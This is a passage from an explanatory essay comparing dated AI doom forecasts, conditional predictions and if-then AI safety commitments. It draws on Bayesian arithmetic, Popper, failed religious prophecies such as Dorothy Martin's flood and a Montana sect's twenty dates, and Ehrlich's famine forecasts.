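# How Dated Doom Forecasts and If-Then AI Safety Commitments Keep or Lose Credibility

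## Two kinds of warning and what it means when nothing happens

Researchers, writers and some of the companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) have warned that it could cause a catastrophe, possibly even human extinction. Some give a date, or a probability that the catastrophe will happen by a certain year. Others name a condition, usually a level of ability that an AI system might reach, and say what would follow or what they would do about it. Both kinds of warning are much older than AI. Preachers have dated the end of the world, scientists have dated famines and earthquakes, and weather services warn of tornadoes that often don't arrive.

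A warner in any of these fields needs credibility, the extent to which an audience believes the warner and acts on the next warning. People can act on a warning without believing it, as when they scoff at a siren but still go down to the cellar. Non-occurrence, the passing of time without the catastrophe, strains credibility. How much a decade without the catastrophe should count against a warner depends on exactly what the warner said.

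### Forecasts, predictions and promises

A dated forecast is a claim that an event will happen by a given time, with or without a stated probability. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI overtakes the best human researchers around the year of its title, is a prominent recent example. In an older example, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the dangers of AI, claimed that nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010", according to The Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025).

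A conditional prediction is a claim that one event will follow if another happens, and it doesn't commit the speaker to do anything. Yudkowsky has also made one, in his 2025 book with Nate Soares. Its title, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives no date. According to The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, they argue that life on Earth will end if AI companies build AI smarter than humans at everything.

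An if-then commitment is a promise to take a stated action, such as adding safeguards or pausing, if a stated condition is met. In 2023, Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next defined capability level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Unlike a forecaster, who makes a claim about the world, a promiser makes a claim about their own conduct and has some control over whether it comes true.

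### Karnofsky's formula

Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of if-then commitments for AI in 2023, set out their general form in a September 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment. If a model has capability X, its developer must already have mitigations Y in place, and will delay deployment or development if it needs more time to prepare them. Karnofsky discloses that his spouse is the president of Anthropic and that the marriage gives him financial exposure to both Anthropic and OpenAI, so he is not a neutral party.

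Capability X is the trigger of the commitment, and the mitigations are its safeguards. Karnofsky calls the trigger a tripwire capability, meaning one that could pose a serious catastrophic risk and so would call for strong and possibly costly protections. In his example, an AI has the tripwire capability if it can advise a malicious person interactively, well enough to give that person a substantial chance (he suggests more than 10%) of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon of mass destruction. He pictures someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend, and no deep expertise.

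In the example, the developer may then deploy the model only in ways that reliably prevent a determined user from extracting the advice. It must also store the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, where a terrorist group would be highly unlikely to get them. A developer that cannot do this should neither deploy the model nor keep it. Karnofsky adds that in practice this probably means pausing development once there are warning signs that a model is approaching the tripwire.

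Three months later, in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) considered which capabilities deserve this treatment. He wanted capabilities that might emerge relatively soon and had a plausible route to real harm. The safeguards also had to be difficult, because a developer can apply an easy fix at once and doesn't need an elaborate promise. Finally, each capability had to carry either a nontrivial likelihood of a catastrophe costing more than $100 billion or a substantial likelihood of one costing more than $10 billion. He listed six candidates: two concern chemical and biological weapons (help for a novice, and help for a moderately resourced state programme), two concern cyberattacks, one concerns a dramatic fall in the cost of persuading people, and the last is the automation or dramatic acceleration of AI research itself. He called the list a sketch and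 said that further analysis might undermine the case for any of them.

His remaining criterion was that the description of a tripwire should guide the design of a test. The usual tests in 2024, such as answering questions about biology, were much easier than the dangerous tasks they stood in for. A model that does badly on an easy test is probably far from the tripwire, but doing well on one shows very little. Karnofsky therefore proposed "limit evals", the hardest evaluations that anyone could in principle run within a year or so. For the weapons example, the model would have to guide an amateur through the whole of a harmless task as difficult as making the weapon. A model that passed might still lack the dangerous ability in the real world, but no practical test would remain to show it, and he argued that the developer should then assume there is a strong possibility that the model has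 the ability. He also conceded that it will probably never be possible to rule out a tripwire capability completely.

Part of the appeal of if-then commitments is political. People who expect a dangerous capability next year and people who think it will never arrive can support the same commitment, because the first group expects it to bring safeguards soon and the second expects it to require little beyond testing. A dated forecast cannot unite the two groups, because they disagree about the date.

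### What would show each form wrong

A dated forecast fails when its date passes without the event. Yudkowsky's claim about nanotechnology failed at the end of 2010, and anyone could see that without special knowledge. If the forecaster gave a probability below 100%, the event's failure to happen by the date counts against the forecast without refuting it, and it counts more the higher the probability was.

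A conditional prediction fails when its condition comes true and the predicted event does not follow. The prediction in Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would fail if somebody built an AI smarter than humans at everything and people were still alive. Only a failure could be recorded, because nobody would be left if the prediction came true. Even a failure would be open to dispute, since the title does not say how soon after the AI is built everyone would die.

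A commitment fails when a model reaches the trigger and the developer does not take the promised action. It also fails when the developer withdraws the promise first, with one arguable exception. The Carnegie primer allowed for "escape clauses", under which a developer may stop complying if a rival outside the scheme is close to building more capable models, and a developer that uses a clause written in advance has arguably kept to the terms. The problem is an exit broad enough to cover any change of mind. A company can rewrite its own policy before it binds, which a forecaster cannot do with a published date. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reports that Anthropic removed its pause commitment in 2026. One critic, in the discussion under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that nobody has committed to pausing "if you can simply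 change the commitment any time".

Quiet years directly test only the dated forecast, because they neither contradict a conditional prediction nor require someone who made a conditional promise to act. *A Theory of Conditional Assertion* (2019) opens with W. V. Quine's remark that if the "if" part of a conditional affirmation turns out false, the affirmation is "as if it had never been made".

Quine's remark goes slightly too far when applied to commitments. A company that has promised to act at a trigger must keep testing for it and have safeguards ready, and outsiders can see some of that work, or notice its absence, long before any model reaches the trigger. If a year passes and no company announces a trigger, it may be that no model reached one, or that the evidence was unclear and the people judging it had reasons to wait. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, describes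 a "grey zone" in which a developer can no longer make a good case that the risk from a model is low but cannot show convincingly that it is high. He writes that he felt enormous pressure inside Anthropic to declare that its systems lacked the relevant capabilities, although he does not think the company made unreasonable calls.

### Popper on prediction and prophecy

The philosopher Karl Popper made a similar distinction in the mid-twentieth century, with Marxist theories of history as his main target. Popper (1962), in *Conjectures and Refutations*, argued that ordinary scientific predictions are conditional. For example, if the temperature of the water in a kettle changes in a certain way, the water will boil. If goods are short, prices are controlled and punishment is ineffective, a black market will develop. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* gives the general form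 as "If X takes place, then Y will take place", and contrasts it with the unconditional prophecy, "Y will take place".

Popper held that scientists can justify an unconditional prediction by combining a conditional claim with a claim that its condition is met. A physician who knows that scarlet fever brings a certain kind of rash, and has diagnosed scarlet fever in a patient, can say outright that the rash will come. A dated forecast of an AI catastrophe likewise combines a conditional claim about what very capable AI would do with a claim that somebody will build it by the date. Yudkowsky and Soares state only the first claim in their title. A missed date does not by itself show whether the forecaster misjudged the danger or only the speed of engineering.

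Popper doubted that anyone could take the second step for human history. Long-range prophecy works for eclipses because the solar system is isolated, stationary and repetitive, and modern society is none of these. He also argued that nobody can scientifically predict what they will only discover later, or a future that depends on those discoveries. This bears closely on AI, because a forecast of when AI will pass some threshold is largely a forecast of discoveries. He would also have rejected a forecast that relied on a trend instead of a law, because a trend can change or reverse when the conditions behind it change.

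This is a serious objection to confident dates. It has less force against a forecaster who says "perhaps 20% by 2030", because that forecaster doesn't claim to have derived the year from a law. The objection also doesn't by itself show that conditional warnings are better. A warning about what happens if a civilisation lives alongside an AI that exceeds it at everything has the same if-then form as Popper's scientific predictions. But people have tested the prediction that heated water will boil countless times, and nobody has yet observed a civilisation in that situation.

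Elsewhere in the same book, Popper gives the main argument against warnings that no uneventful year can count against. He was impressed by the risk in Einstein's theory, which implied that starlight passing near the sun would bend. An eclipse expedition in 1919 could have found that it did not, which would have refuted the theory. Popper concluded from such cases that a good theory rules out certain events, and that the more it rules out, the better it is. He called irrefutability a vice and thought it a soothsayer's trick to predict so vaguely that the prediction can hardly fail. By this standard, a warning that rules out nothing about the next ten years gives its audience little information about them.

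Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, press this point against Yudkowsky and Soares. They concede that it would be unreasonable to demand a hostile superintelligence as evidence, so they ask for predictions about earlier and weaker systems. They argue that a theory with testable consequences only for future superintelligent AI is "functionally unfalsifiable". They have a stake in the dispute, since they write for the AI company Mechanize and begin by noting that critics say their work will destroy the world. Their demand is still fair. Someone who gives a conditional warning can make uneventful years count as evidence by saying in advance what milder signs should appear before the condition is met, and what their absence would mean.

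However, "unfalsifiable" is too strong a word for the bare conditional, which would be proved false if someone built the thing and people survived. But that test may come very late. Popper himself denied that an untestable idea is therefore unimportant or meaningless, since he thought nearly all scientific theories began as myths. Such an idea just can't be said to have evidence behind it. An audience that hears only "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" has a reason to examine the argument, and the years without catastrophe neither strengthen nor weaken that reason.

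A promise also means little if its trigger is so vague that the company never has to break it. Popper insisted that people agree beforehand on which observations would refute a theory, and Karnofsky's limit evals similarly specify in advance which test results would meet a trigger. Karnofsky complained in 2024 that company policies used phrases such as "meaningfully improved assistance", which leave a lot of room for interpretation once a model starts doing well on the easy tests.

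A single failed prediction seldom destroys a theory that people have other reasons to hold. Imre Lakatos, a critic of Popper, argued that if astronomers had not found Neptune where Newton's theory placed it, they would have blamed the atmosphere or an unseen belt of asteroids and kept the theory. When a dated forecast fails, it usually makes more sense to ask how far belief in the theory behind it should fall.

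### How far belief should fall

A listener can answer that question with Bayes' rule, a basic result of probability theory, if they can put numbers on their initial belief in each competing account and on how likely the outcome was under each one. They multiply each belief by the probability of what happened under that account, then rescale the results to add up to 100%. Belief shifts toward the accounts under which the outcome was more likely.

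Suppose a forecaster's account of the danger implies a 70% chance of catastrophe by a certain date, and a rival account implies 5%. The listener finds them equally believable. Picture 1,000 possible worlds, 500 for each account. In the forecaster's 500, catastrophe strikes by the date in 350 and the other 150 stay quiet. In the rival's 500, it strikes in 25 and 475 stay quiet. The date passes and nothing happens, so the listener must be in one of the 625 quiet worlds. The forecaster's account is right in 150 of those, which is 24%. In symbols, with *F* for the forecaster's account and *R* for the rival:

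P(*F* | quiet) = P(*F*) × P(quiet | *F*) / [P(*F*) × P(quiet | *F*) + P(*R*) × P(quiet | *R*)] = (0.5 × 0.3) / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 0.24

If the forecaster makes a second and a third forecast on the same terms, and both miss, belief drops to 9% and then to about 3%. This assumes the misses are independent. If all three dates rest on the same mistaken assumption, the later misses add less new evidence, and belief should fall less.

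A more cautious forecaster loses little credibility after a miss. Had the stated chance been 10%, one miss would leave belief in the account at 49%, and it would take about 21 independent misses to lower belief as much as a single miss does for the 70% account. The cautious forecaster also gains less if the catastrophe happens, since belief in the 10% account rises only to 67%, compared with 93% for the 70% account.

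The same arithmetic works for a promise. Suppose there is again a 50% chance that the promiser is sincere. Suppose also that when the trigger occurs, a sincere promiser would break the promise 10% of the time, because of error or extreme pressure, and an insincere one would break it 70% of the time.

| What the listener sees | Chance of this if the warner is right or sincere | Chance of this otherwise | Belief afterwards (from 50%) |
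|---|---|---|---|
| A 70% forecast misses once | 30% | 95% | 24% |
| Three independent 70% forecasts miss | 2.7% | 85.7% | 3% |
| A 10% forecast misses once | 90% | 95% | 49% |
| No model reaches the trigger | the same in both cases | the same in both cases | 50% |
| A model reaches the trigger and the promiser breaks the promise | 10% | 70% | 12.5% |
| A model reaches the trigger and the promiser keeps the promise | 90% | 30% | 75% |

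While no model reaches the trigger, the audience's belief that the company is sincere stays at 50%, because a sincere company and an insincere one look alike. If a model does reach it and the company breaks its promise, the company loses more credibility than a forecaster does by missing one 70% forecast. These probabilities are invented, and an audience that trusts companies less would start well below 50%.

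Losing faith in a forecaster is different from losing faith in the danger. The Guardian allows that a person can be "a serial doom-monger, and still be right". The rival account can be split in two, with 25% on "the danger is real but will come later" and 25% on "there is no such danger". Both accounts give a 5% chance of catastrophe by the date (from some other cause, in the second case). If the date passes without a catastrophe, belief in each rises to 38%. Belief in the forecaster's account falls from 50% to 24%, but belief that the danger is real, on one timetable or another, falls only from 75% to 62%.

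The calculation for forecasts also assumes that the warning didn't change the event's probability. Popper called a prediction's influence on the event it predicts the "Oedipus effect", after the oracle whose prophecy led to the killing it foretold. A warning can also lead people to prevent the event, which makes the warning look mistaken afterwards. If everyone expected the warning to prevent the event, then the date was likely to pass without incident whether or not the warning was sound, and the miss should barely change the listener's mind.

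Withdrawal is harder to score. A promiser who drops a commitment before any model reaches the trigger may have learned that it was badly designed, or may have expected to have to act on it soon and not wanted to. How far a withdrawal should lower belief in the promiser's sincerity depends on how much more often insincere promisers withdraw than sincere ones. If they withdraw twice as often, a withdrawal lowers the probability that the promiser is sincere from 50% to 33%. If both kinds withdraw equally often, because the world changed in ways that made the promise foolish for anyone, the probability should not change.

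## Religious groups whose dates for the end of the world passed

A listener who follows Bayes' rule believes a forecaster less after each missed date. *When Prophecy Fails*, a 1956 book by the American psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter, described a small group who seemed to believe more strongly after a missed date, but its account now looks unreliable. The book became one of the best-known case studies in psychology, and many scholars of religion still hold that groups usually outlive a failed date for the end of the world. A better-documented case suggests that missed dates do a forecaster considerable harm even when the group carries on.

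### Dorothy Martin's flood

Kelly (2025), in *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, retells the book's story before disputing it. Dorothy Martin, a housewife in the Chicago area, believed that extraterrestrials sent her messages by guiding her hand as she wrote. In 1954 she believed they had told her that a great flood would come on 21 December and that flying saucers would rescue her followers the day before. Her most important followers were Charles Laughead, a doctor at Michigan State University's health centre, and his wife Lillian. The psychologists and several paid observers joined the group, pretending to believe.

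On 20 December the followers waited at Martin's house. They had taken the metal out of their clothes and practised a password, "I left my hat at home". Several pick-up times passed and no flying saucer came. Early the next morning Martin wrote down a new message, which said that the group had spread so much light that the flood had been cancelled. The group, which had turned most reporters away until then, rang the newspapers and invited the saucers to try again on Christmas Eve.

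Festinger and his co-authors explained this with their theory of cognitive dissonance. A person whose belief clashes with the facts feels discomfort and tries to reduce it. Someone who has given up a job for a prophecy can't easily drop the prophecy, so they explain the failure away and then look for converts, because a belief seems more likely to be true if more people share it. Festinger and his co-authors expected this only under five conditions, which *Fifteen Years of Failed Prophecy* (Balch, Domitrovich and colleagues, 1997) lists. Members must believe deeply and must have acted on the belief in ways that are hard to undo. The prediction must be specific enough to fail, and it must undeniably have failed. The believers must also have each other's support.

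### Kelly's rebuttal

The case made in *When Prophecy Fails* depends on the group having recruited little before the prophecy failed and a great deal afterward. Kelly found plenty of earlier recruiting in the researchers' notes, which were in a recently unsealed box of Festinger's papers, and in flying-saucer magazines of the time. The book says that Charles Laughead wrote to more than fifty editors and publishers in August 1954 and that apparently none of them printed his warning, but the magazine *Roundhouse* printed it in September and a sequel in October. The first letter also announced a forthcoming book of Martin's teachings. Martin told observers that the police were watching her because of her work with high-school students, and that her job until the cataclysm was to gather new followers.

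*When Prophecy Fails* also seems to count similar events differently depending on when they happened. In early December a man came to the door selling cemetery plots, and Martin and a follower spent over an hour explaining the prophecy to him. The book treats this as part of a period of minimal recruiting. On 18 December an Air Force sergeant heard a similar explanation for an hour and a half, and the book presents his visit as an example of the group's recruiting technique. A defender of the book could reply that the saucers had already failed to arrive once by the 18th, so the sergeant's visit did follow a disappointment. That reply would also apply to some of Kelly's evidence from the last days before the predicted flood, but not to the letters and magazine articles from the summer and autumn.

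An observer who visited on Christmas Day, after the prophecy had failed, saw nobody leading the group or recruiting. The group soon broke up. In 1955 Martin told the editor of another saucer magazine that she "really didn't expect to be picked up physically", and within two years she told an Arizona newspaper that nobody could know the hour of such events. She then worked for many years as a spiritual teacher under the name Sister Thedra. Her later followers compiled twenty-four volumes of her teachings, and Kelly reports that none of them defends the flood prophecy or the message that cancelled it.

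The notes also describe researchers taking part in what they were supposed to be observing. Martin's group believed Riecken was a spiritual authority, called him Brother Henry and waited for his messages. On the night of the failure, Riecken mocked Martin's first attempt at an explanation and walked out. Laughead followed him, and when Riecken asked for help with his doubts, Laughead spoke about everything he had given up and said, "I can't afford to doubt". Riecken then went back inside and announced that his doubts were gone. Martin brightened and wrote the message that became central to the book. Another observer invented a prophetic dream, faked messages from space and helped turn away a child welfare worker who had come to check on the Laugheads' children.

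With that much interference, nobody can say what the group would have done if left alone. Kelly also accuses Festinger and his coauthors of deliberate misrepresentation. The notes do show that they knew about the earlier recruiting, and Festinger changed the story within a year. The 1956 book describes 33 people who attended meetings in Michigan, of whom only eight were heavily committed, while his 1957 book gives Martin a following of 25 to 30 who "believed completely". It is harder to tell from the notes whether he lied or persuaded himself, but that matters less here than whether the reported effect happened.

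Kelly's critics accept much of this but not all his conclusions. In The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, Aaron Gulyas, a historian of UFO beliefs, calls the focus on recruiting "a bit narrow" and says that Martin and the Laugheads became more committed to UFOs after the failure. He also doubts that the study's flaws do much to weaken the idea of cognitive dissonance, which has a large literature of its own. *Prophecy and Dissonance* (2009) had already objected that scholars had reduced the whole test of the 1956 book to whether believers seek converts after a failure.

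Kelly replies to Gulyas's point about UFOs that a general belief in aliens was common in those circles and did not depend on Martin, so only continued belief in her flood or its cancellation should count. That is a fair standard for judging the prophecy, but "recanted" is a strong word for what Martin did, since she denied having expected a physical rescue and did not say that she had been wrong. Charles Laughead suggested that "maybe it was our spirits that were lifted", though The Debrief attributes the remark to Martin. Kelly found no record that either of the Laugheads formally recanted.

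It is also uncertain how far the failure caused the break-up. Kelly himself cites a history of the period that says local saucer groups often lasted only a few months. Martin left the area under threat of commitment to a mental hospital, and the Laugheads were fighting for custody of their children. The case shows only that some believers held on for a few days, with encouragement from a psychologist, and then stopped promoting the prophecy.

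### Whether groups usually survive

Scholars of new religions doubted the claim about recruiting long before Kelly. Melton (1985), in *Spiritualization and Reaffirmation*, noted that nobody had managed to replicate it and proposed discarding it. One attempt was a study of an American Pentecostal group. About 135 members went into fallout shelters on 4 July to await a nuclear attack and stayed for 42 days. When they came out, they told one another that their faith was stronger, reread the prophecies, and decided that no one had predicted an imminent attack. They made no extra effort to find converts.

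Melton still accepted the 1956 account's other claim, that the groups survive. He wrote that times of testing "tend to strengthen, not destroy, religious groups", because members share other beliefs, rituals and friendships besides the prediction. After a failure they comfort each other, which he called reaffirmation, and reinterpret the predicted event as something invisible, which he called spiritualization.

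Melton's main example is the Millerites, followers of the American Bible student William Miller, who expected Christ to return in 1843 and then on two dates in 1844. Miller confessed his error, but many of his followers, whom Melton puts at about 50,000, did not give up. Hiram Edson, a local leader in New York State, concluded from the Letter to the Hebrews that on 22 October 1844 Christ had entered the inner room of a sanctuary in heaven, where no one on earth could see him. Those who agreed became the Seventh-day Adventists, a church that now has millions of members. Other Millerites kept setting dates, and after each disappointment fewer people accepted the next date.

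Melton describes a similar course of events for Joanna Southcott, an English prophet who announced in 1814, aged 64, that she would bear a holy child. No child came, and she died soon afterwards. Her disciple George Turner kept most of the movement together by teaching that the child had gone straight to heaven, but then predicted its return in 1820. That failure destroyed his credibility, and the followers turned to John Wroe, who said the wait would be indefinite. The undated version of the belief lasted, but it included no prediction for any particular year.

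In a 1999 review of the field, Lorne Dawson, another scholar of new religions, warned against relying on Martin's group because so many of its members were undercover researchers, but he agreed that many groups survive a failed prophecy. Kelly (2025), in *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal*, argues that this is false and that the literature suffers from survivorship bias, because it draws conclusions only from groups that lasted long enough to be noticed.

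Suppose 100 groups each set a date, and 80 of them break up within months of its passing. Researchers hear about all 20 survivors, which still have buildings, newsletters and members to interview, but only about 10 of the other 80. Of the 30 groups they know about, 20 survived, so they report a survival rate of 67% when the true rate is 20%.

Kelly argues that even without this correction, the most common outcome in the published case studies is that the group ends. In his paper on Martin, he checked the evidence in the two reviews. Melton and Dawson both counted Martin's group as a survivor. Of five groups that Melton offered as survivors, two fell apart immediately, one lost a large part of its membership, and Kelly could not verify what happened to another. Dawson counted a Canadian group as a survivor although his own source said that it no longer existed.

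These checks weaken the claim that survival is normal. They don't give a reliable failure rate, because nobody has a full list of groups that set dates, and small religious groups often break up without any failed prophecy. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as survival. A movement that loses most of its members but keeps a devoted few has survived in Melton's sense, even though its prophet has lost most of the audience.

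Kelly also found that groups that take their date from a widely accepted authority, such as the Bible, do better after a failure than groups that rely on a new one, such as a leader's private revelations or claim to be divine. This is probably because the first kind of group can decide that someone misread the authority and go on trusting it. Edson could go back to Hebrews and look for Miller's mistake. Martin's followers had only her messages, and if those were wrong about the flood, they had little reason to trust the next one. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the authority, because a Bible-based movement can also recruit from existing churches and usually offers much besides a date.

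### Twenty dates in Montana

Balch and colleagues followed one group through many failed predictions, while most of this research follows a group through only one. The Baha'is Under the Provisions of the Covenant were a sect in Missoula, Montana, outside the mainstream Baha'i faith. Their founder, Leland Jensen, was a chiropractor who had his first revelation while in prison for sexually molesting a fifteen-year-old patient. He supported his claims with Bible prophecy, Baha'i writings and the measurements of pyramids. Jensen claimed thousands of followers worldwide, but the sect probably never had more than 200 members nationwide.

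Between 1979 and 1995 Jensen and his deputy, Neal Chase, made twenty dated predictions. Jensen first predicted that a nuclear war on 29 April 1980 would kill a third of humanity within an hour. He then predicted that Halley's comet would start breaking up over the earth in April 1986 and crash a year later. Chase made the other eighteen predictions in the 1990s, with Jensen's approval. In most of them, he predicted that terrorists would destroy New York with a nuclear bomb.

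The researchers carried out four studies as participant observers between 1980 and 1996. They went to weekly meetings, teaching sessions and potluck dinners, and conducted 47 formal interviews with members. They also talked to Jensen and to former members. Balch and two students spent the night of 29 April 1980 in three of the sect's fallout shelters. The team collected press releases and newsletters containing the predictions and the excuses. They found seven kinds of explanation for the failed predictions.

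| Explanation for the failure | How Jensen or Chase used it |
|---|---|
| The prediction came true spiritually | When the comet missed in 1986, Jensen said that a "spiritual stone" had hit the earth |
| It came true physically, but in an unexpected way | Jensen said that calls from reporters in 1980 fulfilled a verse about an angel pouring a bowl into the air |
| Someone miscalculated | Chase had dated the bombing of New York to 29 November 1992. After the World Trade Center bombing of 26 February 1993, he found a verse that added "a season", which he took to mean three months |
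| It was a prediction, not a prophecy | Chase said that he and Jensen only interpreted the Bible, so they could not be false prophets |
| The leaders had a duty to warn | Chase said that if they had kept silent and New York had burned, they would have had blood on their hands |
| God granted a reprieve | Jensen said in 1980 that God had allowed more time to recruit the 144,000 people who would enter his kingdom |
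| It was a test of faith | Jensen later called the 1980 date "God's fire drill" |

Some of these explanations are worse than others. Admitting a miscalculation at least admits an error, although Chase fitted the correction to a bombing that had already happened (and three months from 29 November is the end of February, not the 26th). A claim of spiritual fulfilment is compatible with any outcome, which is Popper's complaint about soothsayers. The duty to warn is a respectable argument, because a disaster can be worth warning about even when it probably won't happen, but someone who relies on that argument has to admit the doubt when giving the warning. Before the 1980 date, Jensen had written that a religion which could not predict the exact moment of the apocalypse "lacks Divine Guidance". In October 1994, after a long run of failures, Chase announced that the sect had "a 100 percent track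 record".

Jensen and Chase behaved much as Festinger's theory predicts. After each failure they sent out press releases, some to the Vatican and the United Nations, gave interviews, and told members to recruit, but the members mostly did not. In 1980 the sect met all five of the theory's conditions. Members had built and stocked shelters and handed out thousands of leaflets, and the prediction was specific to the minute. At the first meeting after the prediction failed, Jensen shouted at them to teach as never before and brought a large box of books for them to distribute, but nobody took any. Recruiting, which had been energetic before the date, stopped, and attendance fell sharply.

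In Missoula, no one left the group for six months, and those who then did usually gave reasons other than the failed prophecy, such as quarrels over doctrine. The branches in Wyoming and Arkansas disbanded. The members who stayed accepted that God had been testing them, and many felt that they had neglected the rest of their religion because of the prophecy.

By 1986 Jensen's followers had taken their shelters apart. Jensen said the mountains would protect Missoula and three days would be enough to gather supplies. Members read eagerly about comets, but they also began preparing excuses before the date. Some suggested that the comet was a distraction from asteroids, others that it was another test, and others that Jensen was "only a man". On the eve of the predicted disaster they held a potluck dinner at which nobody mentioned the comet, and the next morning they went to work.

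In the 1990s the leaders began predicting local disasters that would lead up to the end of the world by stages, rather than the end itself. From 1993 they also hedged in advance, as ordinary members had done for years. One date they gave for the bombing of New York was 4 September 1993, the anniversary of the death of Jensen's wife. Before the day was over, Jensen was suggesting that the true date might be the anniversary of her burial. Members hardly prepared, except on two occasions when some packed their belongings and camped outdoors in case of earthquakes. Members were recruiting again, but few recruiters stressed the dates, and one of Jensen's firmest supporters told prospective members not to trust them.

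The evidence points more towards members learning from failed predictions than towards survivorship bias, which could also operate inside the sect if those who cared most about the dates left and the indifferent stayed. Members who had been through the failures of the 1980s took the new predictions least seriously, while some newer members still went to civil defence workshops and stored survival gear. One member said he wasn't too concerned because several earlier predictions had not come true, which is roughly how a Bayesian would reason.

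By 1996 the researchers found only one member who still placed much emphasis on the predictions. A former officer of the sect told them, "I think we're immune to it now." Yet most members still believed in Jensen's mission and expected an apocalypse at some point. They put their energy into a choir, a television show and a twelve-person council meant to prepare for the government of the world. Defections rose in the 1990s, but the researchers attributed them to doctrine and to the council's interference in private lives.

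This sect would count as a survivor in a tally of groups, but it had failed as a source of warnings because its own members no longer acted on them. Balch and colleagues studied only this small sect, which had an unusual founder, and they call their findings more suggestive than conclusive. Still, their study followed the same community for longer than most others did, and it distinguishes loyalty to the warner from readiness to act on the next warning, which Melton and Kelly tend to merge in their argument. Jensen kept much of his followers' loyalty. He also had more to lose than they did by admitting a mistake, which may be why he and Chase kept defending the dates after everyone else had lost interest.

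### Jonah's forty days

Jensen's claim of a reprieve has a biblical precedent. In the Book of Jonah, God sends the prophet to the Assyrian city of Nineveh to warn, "Yet forty days, and Nineveh shall be overthrown." The people believe him. They fast and put on sackcloth, and their king orders them to give up violence. God sees that they have changed and does not destroy the city. Jonah is furious. He says he had tried to run away from the task because he knew God was merciful and expected this to happen. In one traditional Jewish reading, he is afraid that people will call him a false prophet.

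Religious groups whose dates passed could have quoted Jeremiah 18:7–10 in their defense. Melton points to the test in Deuteronomy 18, under which a prophet whose words do not come true did not speak for God. Jonah failed that test when Nineveh survived the fortieth day. But in Jeremiah, God says that he will relent if a nation he has threatened to destroy turns from its evil, and that he will withdraw a promise to build up a nation if it does evil. Every announcement of doom is therefore conditional, even when the condition is unstated. The rule in Jeremiah amounts to an if-then commitment because the speaker, God, controls the outcome. Jonah only delivered the message, and he left out the condition.

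Another passage in Jeremiah describes how an audience might treat such a warning long afterwards. In chapter 26, Jeremiah is on trial for his life for predicting the ruin of Jerusalem. Some elders defend him by recalling the prophet Micah, who had said about a century earlier that the city would become a heap of rubble. They say the city survived because King Hezekiah listened to Micah and God relented. They cite this as a reason to spare Jeremiah, and do not call Micah a false prophet.

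Most scholars read Jonah as a story rather than a record of events in Assyria, so it is evidence of how its writers and readers thought about warnings. In *How Prophecy Succeeds*, Chryssides (2010) argues that neither biblical scholars nor the Watch Tower Society, the organisation of the Jehovah's Witnesses, shares Festinger's idea of prophecy as a prediction that is liable to fail. If a prophet's purpose is to make people change, Nineveh's survival is a success.

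The same reasoning is open to abuse, because anyone whose date has passed can say that God changed his mind. Martin said it in 1954 and Jensen in 1980. In the story of Nineveh, by contrast, the whole city visibly acted before the deadline, and Jeremiah's rule defines what counts as a reason for relenting. Nobody outside Martin's living room could have checked whether her group had spread enough light, and no nation had repented by 29 April 1980. Even a visible change of course doesn't prove that a self-defeating warning was sound, because people who have acted on it can't see what would have happened if they hadn't.

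## Famine, climate and Year 2000 warnings with dates

Scientists and engineers who predicted disasters by a certain date have used most of the Montana sect's excuses, except the claim that God relented. Their forecasts are easier to check than a prophet's because famine deaths, metal prices and computer failures leave records. The Year 2000 computer bug may not have caused a disaster because people believed the warning.

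### Ehrlich's famines

Paul Ehrlich, a Stanford biologist who studied butterflies, published *The Population Bomb* in 1968. According to Smithsonian Magazine, he and his wife Anne drafted it from his lecture notes in about three weeks, after the head of the Sierra Club asked for a book that might influence that year's presidential election. In the opening, quoted in Reason's *Doomster Paul Ehrlich Unrepentant*, Ehrlich predicted, with no stated probability or conditions, that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now" and that nothing could prevent a substantial rise in the world's death rate.

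The book's opening lines are clearly predictions, but he was less definite elsewhere. It also includes several scenarios that he labelled possibilities, not predictions, though critics have often treated them as forecasts. Reason magazine also says he predicted four billion deaths, 65 million of them American, but those numbers come from a 1970 magazine piece that he wrote as an imagined look back from the year 2000.

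The book had sold more than two million copies by 1971, and Ehrlich appeared on Johnny Carson's *Tonight Show* more than twenty times, according to The Conversation. Famines in the 1970s, in countries including Ethiopia, Bangladesh and Cambodia, killed perhaps a few million people, not hundreds of millions, and the world's death rate kept falling. Noahpinion's *Why Paul Ehrlich got everything wrong* attributes this to the Green Revolution, in which new crop varieties and farming methods raised harvests enormously, and to population growth slowing to less than half its rate when Ehrlich wrote. People now eat more calories on average than they did in 1968.

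The book was probably not a self-defeating warning that prevented the famine by frightening people into growing more food. Plant breeders had been working on the new wheat since the 1940s, and Indian farmers were sowing it before the book came out. Ehrlich had also written that no crash programme could help, which rules out defending his forecast this way. Forty years later, an interviewer for Publishers Weekly suggested to him that he had predicted severe crises "unless there was a significant drop in the global birthrate". That conditional prediction is much easier to defend, since birth rates did drop. In his reply, Ehrlich said that the Green Revolution had been more successful than he and Anne expected.

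A false alarm can do harm when people believe it. Some governments acted on fears of overpopulation, and their people suffered greatly. Demsas (2026), in *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything*, recounts that India sterilised more than eight million people in 1976 and 1977, sometimes withholding ration cards from those who refused. Ehrlich had wanted the United States to support compulsory sterilisation there with helicopters and surgical instruments, but India's family planning programme was older than his book, so he was not solely to blame.

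A group of scientists in Illinois had given a far more exact date. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two co-authors calculated that the human population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. DeGeurin (2026), in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*, notes that they expected people to have enough food and to be "squeezed to death" instead. They had fitted a curve to historical estimates of population, with *t* as the year:

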